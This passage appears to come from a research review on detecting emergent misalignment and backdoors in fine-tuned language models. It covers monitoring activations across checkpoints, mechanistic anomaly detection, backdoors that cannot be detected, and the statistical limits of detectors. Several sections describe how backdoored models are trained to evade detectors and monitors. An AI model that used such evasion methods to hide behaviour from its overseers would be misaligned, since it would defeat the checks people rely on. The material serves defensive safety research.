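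For seven concepts, the researchers also measured the distance between the average activations of two contrasting groups of prompts, such as harmful and harmless requests. They divided this by the same distance in the original model, which gives a ratio similar to the one used in Hurtado's refusal gap. Across models and checkpoints, the change in the ratio correlated significantly with the change in behaviour for all seven concepts. The correlation was weakest for coordination with other AI systems (0.57) and strongest for power-seeking (−0.95).

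The correlations for power-seeking and sycophancy were negative and the other five were positive, so a developer would need behavioural scores to learn which direction was bad for each concept. The correlations also combine different models and training methods. Supervised fine-tuning changed both activations and behaviour more than reinforcement learning did, which could produce a strong correlation even if neither changed before the other within a run.

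The checkpoints give little sign that changes in the activations would warn of damage before it appears in behaviour. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on mathematics, the score for following instructions had fallen by 7.4 points by the first checkpoint the researchers tested, out of a final drop of 11.8. Elsewhere, some behaviours worsened early and then partly recovered while the activations kept moving away from the original, so an alarm based on that distance would have grown stronger as the behaviour improved. Elcock and colleagues conclude that stopping early is unlikely to prevent all the damage, because much of it can occur while the model is still learning the task. The result for insecure code is more hopeful, but the two studies measured different behaviours.

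### Evidence from before and after training

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how harmless its answers would be afterward. The predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. They indicate which questions are more likely to get harmful answers, but fitting the predictor required scores from models that had already been fine-tuned.

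Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning moved the activations for training questions and unrelated test questions in similar directions, which helps explain why a monitor can use neutral prompts. In most of their runs, misalignment grew as the training loss fell. The results of Nghiem and colleagues show that loss is still a poor warning sign, because it also falls when a model learns something harmless.

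*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) compared three finished versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and a version further trained on insecure code. The insecure-code version's activations stayed close to the instruction-tuned model's in early layers and moved back towards the base model's in deeper ones, as measured along the direction from the base model to the instruction-tuned model. This suggests where to place a monitor, but the comparison included no intermediate checkpoints, so it gives no evidence about whether the activations or the behaviour changed first.

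### Why damage might grow with the fourth power of time

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why harmless fine-tuning can seem safe for a while and then quickly damage a model's safety. They assume that safety depends mainly on a few directions in weight space, and that moving the weights along these directions changes the model's safe answers a great deal. They also assume that fine-tuning at first moves the weights almost entirely along other directions, which hardly affect those answers.

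The push changes as the weights move. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H is the loss's curvature, the weights after a short time t have moved by approximately

−t g + (t²/2) H g

The first-order term has almost no component along the sensitive directions, but the second-order term can have one because curvature bends the path. Movement along these directions therefore grows with t². The original model is assumed to be at its best on safety, so the loss of alignment grows with the square of that movement, or t⁴. The leading term of this loss is γ²t⁴/8, where γ measures how strongly curvature bends the path towards the sensitive directions.

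Halfway through training, this term is (1/2)⁴, or one sixteenth, of its final size. A tenth of the way through, it is one ten-thousandth. The table shows how each quantity would grow if the formula held for a whole run.

| Share of training time | Total weight change | Movement along sensitive directions | Alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 25% | 25% | 6.25% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 6.25% |
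| 75% | 75% | 56% | 32% |
| 84% | 84% | 71% | 50% |

On this account, half the damage occurs in the last 16% of the run. A measure of movement along the sensitive directions could give early warning. It would reach a tenth of its final value 32% of the way through training, when the alignment loss was 1% of its final value. The loss would not reach a tenth of its final value until 56% of the way through. Total weight change grows earlier still, but it also grows during harmless training. A global statistic would probably have the same problem, because most of the early movement is along directions that do not affect safety.

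The theory is too weak to justify a schedule for real training runs. It assumes very small steps, applies only near the starting point, and requires the curvature to bend the path towards the sensitive directions. If the training data push directly along those directions from the start, as harmful examples may, the loss grows with the square of training time and reaches a quarter of its final size halfway through. The result is also a lower bound, so early damage could be much faster.

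The derivation of the fourth power also has a gap, because it must assume that the error in the bound on alignment loss is negligible. That error is proportional to the cube of the total weight change, which grows in proportion to t. The error therefore grows as t³ and could exceed the t⁴ term when t is small.

Springer and colleagues' main experiments test other parts of the theory. The researchers found that sensitivity was concentrated in a few directions, and they scored how far fine-tuning had moved the weights along them. After full fine-tuning, this score mostly separated dangerous data sets from harmless ones, but with LoRA adapters it had no clear relation to harm. They did not track whether alignment loss grew with the fourth power of time.

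*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) estimates that 8 directions are important for safety and 11 for general ability, which supports the assumption about concentration. It also finds that harmless fine-tuning made some late layers more sensitive. If sensitivity changes during training, the damage need not follow a fixed power of time.

### Effective rank, entropy and intrinsic dimension as the alarm

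None of these studies tracked effective rank, matrix entropy or intrinsic dimension across checkpoints as a warning sign. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) comes closest. It fine-tuned three models on either the 1,000 examples it ranked as most damaging to safety or the 1,000 least damaging, then computed effective rank at each layer from the models' responses to harmful instructions. The models trained on damaging examples had higher effective rank, and the gap widened in deeper layers. But the comparison used harmful prompts and measured the models only after fine-tuning, so it does not show whether effective rank changes before behaviour does, or whether the difference also appears on ordinary text.

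Nghiem and colleagues ran the only direct comparison with named directions, using summaries cruder than effective rank. The distance moved by the average activation ranked checkpoints nearly as well as the seven traits did (AUROC 0.959 against 0.989), but at the chosen threshold it missed 52 dangerous checkpoints, while the traits missed four. Effective rank might do little better, because it also does not record which directions changed.

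Effective rank would be easy to test in the same way. The monitor already runs 115 prompts at every checkpoint, and the same activations would give an effective rank of up to 114 after centring. Researchers could calibrate this measure on the same runs as the seven traits and compare when each alarm went off.

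## What limits detection when the change is unknown

A detector that works well in an experiment may be of little use on a public hub, where nearly every model is clean. Suppose one model in 1,000 is backdoored, and a detector catches 95% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Among 100,000 models, it catches 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7%, are correct.

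Catching every backdoored model would raise the share of alarms that are correct only to 9.1%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. The share also depends on how common backdoors are among the models checked. If one model in ten were backdoored, 91% of the original detector's alarms would be correct. It could therefore be worth running on models that other evidence already makes suspicious.

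A detector can have this problem even if its AUROC is high. The figures in the table apply when the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with equal spread, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of clean models.

| AUROC | Gap between averages, in standard deviations | Backdoored models caught | Correct alarms if 1 in 1,000 is backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.2 | 13% | 1.3% |
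| 0.90 | 1.8 | 30% | 2.9% |
| 0.95 | 2.3 | 50% | 4.8% |
| 0.99 | 3.3 | 83% | 7.7% |

### Thresholds from a few clean models

Lelle had only four clean adapters for each size of Qwen model. If a checker sets the threshold at the highest of four clean scores, a fifth clean adapter has a 20% chance of setting off a false alarm, because each of the five is equally likely to score highest. That 20% is an average over possible sets of four. In one set out of 16, on average, all four scores fall below the median clean score, and the threshold then flags more than half of all clean adapters. Reducing the expected false-positive rate to 1% this way would take 99 clean adapters.

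A small test with no false alarms is also weak evidence of a low false-positive rate. If the true rate is r, the chance of no false alarms among 50 clean models is (1 − r)^50, which is still 5% when r is 5.8%. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested 50 benign adapters for each model family and flagged none, so the rate for any one family could be about 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean models with no false alarms.

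Some published accuracy figures rely on thresholds chosen with information a checker would not have. Pitzalis and colleagues set their threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. They say their accuracy figures therefore measure how well the scores separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, not how the detector would perform in use.

Measuring a statistic at every layer makes false alarms more likely. If a model has 32 layers and each has its own threshold with a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm on a clean model is 27% when the layers vary independently. Neighbouring layers usually vary together, which lowers this chance, but the checker still has to calibrate the whole procedure rather than each layer separately.

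A second detector with the same error rates would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 8.7% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first's. Effective rank, matrix entropy and participation ratio would not have independent errors, because all three summarise the same spectrum.

### An anomaly is not a harm

Even a detector that rarely flagged ordinary models might not be able to tell whether a change it found was harmful. The code-writing models that Bulut built contact a different host when a prompt contains a secret phrase. A company might train the same behaviour so that a phrase sends requests to its own test server. The weights could be almost identical in both cases, and whether the behaviour is harmful would depend on who owns the host.

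Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a backdoor without knowing the attacker's objective, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish on request, and a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears. They consider only backdoors that preserve a model's abilities and reasonable behaviour, since an owner would reject a model that failed ordinary checks.

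Several experiments suggest that even a good backdoor can leave a trace. Activation-matched fine-tuning, which trains a trusted model to imitate the suspect model, ranked prompts without using the trigger or the objective. Haselhorst and colleagues scored these rankings from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the prompts most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.16 to 0.31 for random rankings. WeightWatch and the scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues also succeeded in most of their tests without access to the triggers.

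However, each of these methods needs some other clue, such as text close to the trigger, a memorised training example or the trigger itself. Haselhorst and colleagues also found that the Harry Potter prompts stood out within a few dozen training steps, while many prompts that should not have set off the backdoor still did. A strong signal therefore doesn't prove that a backdoor works reliably.

Someone still has to decide whether the behaviour is harmful. With activation matching, an auditor reads the highest-ranked prompts, and Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner ends with a test for a particular kind of harm. Judging a behaviour is easier than knowing the objective in advance, because an auditor may recognise harm that they would never have thought to look for. With a global statistic, such as an effective rank 3% lower than expected, the auditor has no prompt, phrase or subject to investigate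 and must start a separate search.

A search can also fail when the objective is known. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments, the best search used knowledge of the objective and still missed the trigger more than half the time.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to flag outputs that a model produces for unusual internal reasons, without requiring a person to understand those reasons. The Alignment Research Center set out the problem in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which uses the example of a model that predicts what cameras will show in a vault containing a diamond. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting knowledge held inside a model.) Normally, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. After a theft, they might show one because the thief left a fake or tampered with the cameras. The model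 could predict the same images in both cases, but for different reasons.

In the general version, f(x) is a number computed from the model's output on an input x, and f̄ is its average over a set of trusted inputs. For a new input x*, the detector asks how much of the deviation

f(x*) − f̄

comes from the reasons that explain why f varies on the trusted inputs. As a simple example, suppose that f is the sum of two internal signals, and that only the first varies on trusted inputs. If a new input raises f by 5, with 1 coming from the first signal and 4 from the second, the normal reason explains only a fifth of the deviation.

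This differs from looking for unusual inputs, because how strange an input looks doesn't reliably show whether the model will process it in the normal way. A full solution would need a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations in large networks. ARC was working on the definition and thought there was a good chance that finding explanations would be impossible.

ARC proposed backdoors as a test case because researchers have deliberately planted a second mechanism in the model. It expected that judging a model "at rest", before any attack, would be very difficult, and that recognising an attack when the triggered input arrives would be "radically easier". Computing a global statistic on ordinary text is an attempt at the harder task.

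### EleutherAI's quirky models

EleutherAI tested simpler methods that treat unusual activations as a sign that a model is answering for unusual reasons. Its "quirky" models answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice but use an unreliable rule when it mentions Bob, as in a question about whether Bob thinks a city's population is above a certain number. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* reports that an early detector reached an average AUROC of 0.95, but a detector could have succeeded just by recognising the two names.

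The researchers therefore created 16 names for each character. They trained the detectors on the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names and no examples of the unreliable rule. They tested them on the hardest quarter, with the other 12 names for each character. The best detector using only this training data had an average AUROC of 0.87 on Mistral 7B. It measured the Mahalanobis distance, which is an activation's distance from the trusted average, with each direction scaled by its usual spread. Another detector reached 0.94 but also used the unlabelled test examples as a batch, so it would be better suited to reviewing past activity than to raising an immediate alarm.

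EleutherAI held back Llama 3.1 8B to check its methods. Its *MAD research update 2* reports that all of them performed poorly on this model except on arithmetic. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) gives AUROCs for ten tasks, four of which appear below.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average detector | Mistral 7B, best detector | Llama 3.1 8B, average detector | Llama 3.1 8B, best detector |
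|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

Choosing the best detector in each column requires hindsight, because a checker without labelled examples would not know which one to use. Llama had not learned the unreliable rule on some tasks, which explains part of its poor average. But the detectors also did badly on populations and sentiment, where Llama had learned the rule. In the population task, the correct answers were almost all "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. This flaw alone can't explain the failure, because Mistral was tested on the same questions.

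Johnston and colleagues modelled a probe on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes and trained it on common misconceptions. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, far below Anthropic's 0.99. Their models followed a faulty rule, whereas Anthropic's switched to sabotage. The gap suggests that Anthropic's result depended on the kind of backdoor it tested.

The main predictor of success was how far apart the two groups of activations were:

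S = |μ_Alice − μ_Bob|² / total variance

where the μs are the two groups' average activations and the variance covers both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. If the groups are equal in size, the mixture formula gives their separation a share of S/4 of the total variance, or 2.5% when S is 0.1. With 100 directions that otherwise have equal variance, a separation of that size lowers the effective rank only from 100 to 98.1. Detectors that score single inputs can therefore succeed where effective rank would hardly move, even when half the batch is unusual.

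EleutherAI also tested detectors based on attribution patching, which estimates how much the output would change if part of the model's computation were replaced. *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of them consistently beat detectors that used activations alone. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of different activation-based detectors correlated at 0.97 to 0.99, so these detectors tended to fail on the same tasks. The correlation between one activation-based detector and one attribution-based detector was only 0.60, but simply combining the two kinds of evidence did not improve the results. EleutherAI called its results discouraging and gave the work a lower priority.

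### Tracing an output to trusted examples

A later method does not use activations at all. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* samples many slightly different sets of weights close to the trained ones. For each set, it records the loss on every trusted example and the loss on the original model's own answer to a new input. If two inputs rely on the same parts of the model, their losses should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

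score(x) = average over trusted examples z of corr(loss on z, loss on x)

where each correlation is taken across the sampled weights. A low score means that the trusted examples do not explain the answer. The theory behind the method is that a backdoor must sit mainly in directions of weight space that hardly affect performance on clean data, or an ordinary test would reveal it. Clean and triggered inputs should therefore respond to different changes in the weights.

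The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on several types of language-model backdoor, including in models trained to hide their activations from detectors. This is much better than EleutherAI's result, though the models and tasks were different. The method needs a trusted set and an input that contains the trigger, so it solves the easier of ARC's two tasks. In early tests on image models, it also flagged images that were unlike the training data but not necessarily harmful.

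### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can backdoor certain simple models so that no efficient test can detect the backdoor, even with the weights and training data. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size.

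One version of the theorem assumes that certain lattice problems are hard. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and a typical problem is to find two points that are very close together. Another version, for neural networks with a single hidden layer, assumes that it is hard to find a planted clique, a group of points that are all connected to each other, hidden in a random graph.

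Recent work on lattices does not undermine the first assumption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, examined a new quantum algorithm for some lattices with extra algebraic structure. The theorem relies on general lattices, which lack that structure. CIRG says that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better classical attack on mainstream systems that use either kind of lattice. Other results in the same collection strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. A separate draft in August 2026 seemed to threaten lattice problems more broadly, but fprox's *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (2026) reported that critical errors kept the draft's algorithm from running in polynomial time. None of this work applies to the planted-clique version.

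Goldwasser and colleagues' theorem proves that undetectable backdoors exist for particular training methods, none of which resembles fine-tuning a language model on poisoned text, so it does not show that ordinary backdoors are hidden. They remark that backdoors planted by poisoning data probably do not meet their definition of undetectable, because of the spectral traces that Tran and colleagues found. Still, if the theorem's assumptions hold, no efficient test can certify every possible model as clean, so passing a test can only reduce the suspicion that a model has a backdoor.

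Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest looking for protection that does not depend on detection. For example, a trainer could prove that the training ran exactly as specified. This works best when the customer already knows how to train the model and only needs someone else's computers, and is much harder when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise.

### Models trained against a detector

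Someone who knows which detector an auditor will use may be able to train a model that escapes it. Haselhorst and colleagues tried six times to hide their Harry Potter backdoor from activation matching. An auditor who read the top ten groups of prompts would have missed the backdoor in five of those attempts, although the backdoor worked on fewer than half of its triggers.

The backdoor also became less precise, and in one attempt it activated on 13% of prompts that should not have triggered it. Haselhorst and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary because it covers one backdoor and one kind of evasion.

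The evidence is thinner for statistics computed on weights. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test their spectral features against an attacker trying to imitate a clean spectrum. Sun and colleagues ran this kind of test on their neural-network detector, and it missed most of the backdoored adapters. An attacker could probably evade a single published statistic with a fixed threshold more easily than either method, since they could measure it before uploading the model.

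### A fair test for a global statistic

To test a global statistic fairly, researchers should train models with the same base model, training method, number of steps and random seed, so that they differ only in the poisoned examples. If the clean models come from a different source, the statistic may detect that difference instead. Some control models should have a harmless trigger, such as a code word that makes the model answer in Spanish, and others should be trained on mislabelled examples without a trigger. If the statistic flags these controls as often as the backdoored models, it is responding to conditional or contradictory training, whether or not the result is harmful.

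The researchers should repeat every configuration with several seeds. With three seeds, the estimated standard deviation between clean models has an error of about 50%, which falls to about 16% with 20 seeds. Comparing clean and poisoned models with the same seed is the most sensitive test of whether poison changes the statistic at all. But the alarm threshold has to reflect the full variation between seeds, because someone who downloads a model rarely knows which seed its trainer used.

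The test set should include types of attack that were not used to design the detector, and researchers should report results for each type separately. The spectral detector of Pitzalis and colleagues gave reversed scores to AdaLoRA adapters, which an average over adapter types would have hidden. For the same reason, a detector should have to work on a base model that its designers did not use.

Researchers should choose the statistic, the layer, the prompts, the threshold and whether a high or a low value counts as suspicious before they look at the test models. They then need a fresh set of clean models to measure the false-positive rate. If they tested about 300 clean models and got no false alarms, they could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

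A detector can catch 95% of backdoored models at that false-positive rate only if the backdoor shifts the statistic by about four standard deviations of the clean models' scores, assuming the scores are normally distributed. Lelle's statistic shifted by about 4.2 standard deviations on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which is enough if the estimate from four clean adapters is right. On the 7-billion-parameter model it shifted by 0.26 standard deviations, so it would catch about 2% of the poisoned adapters at the same false-positive rate.
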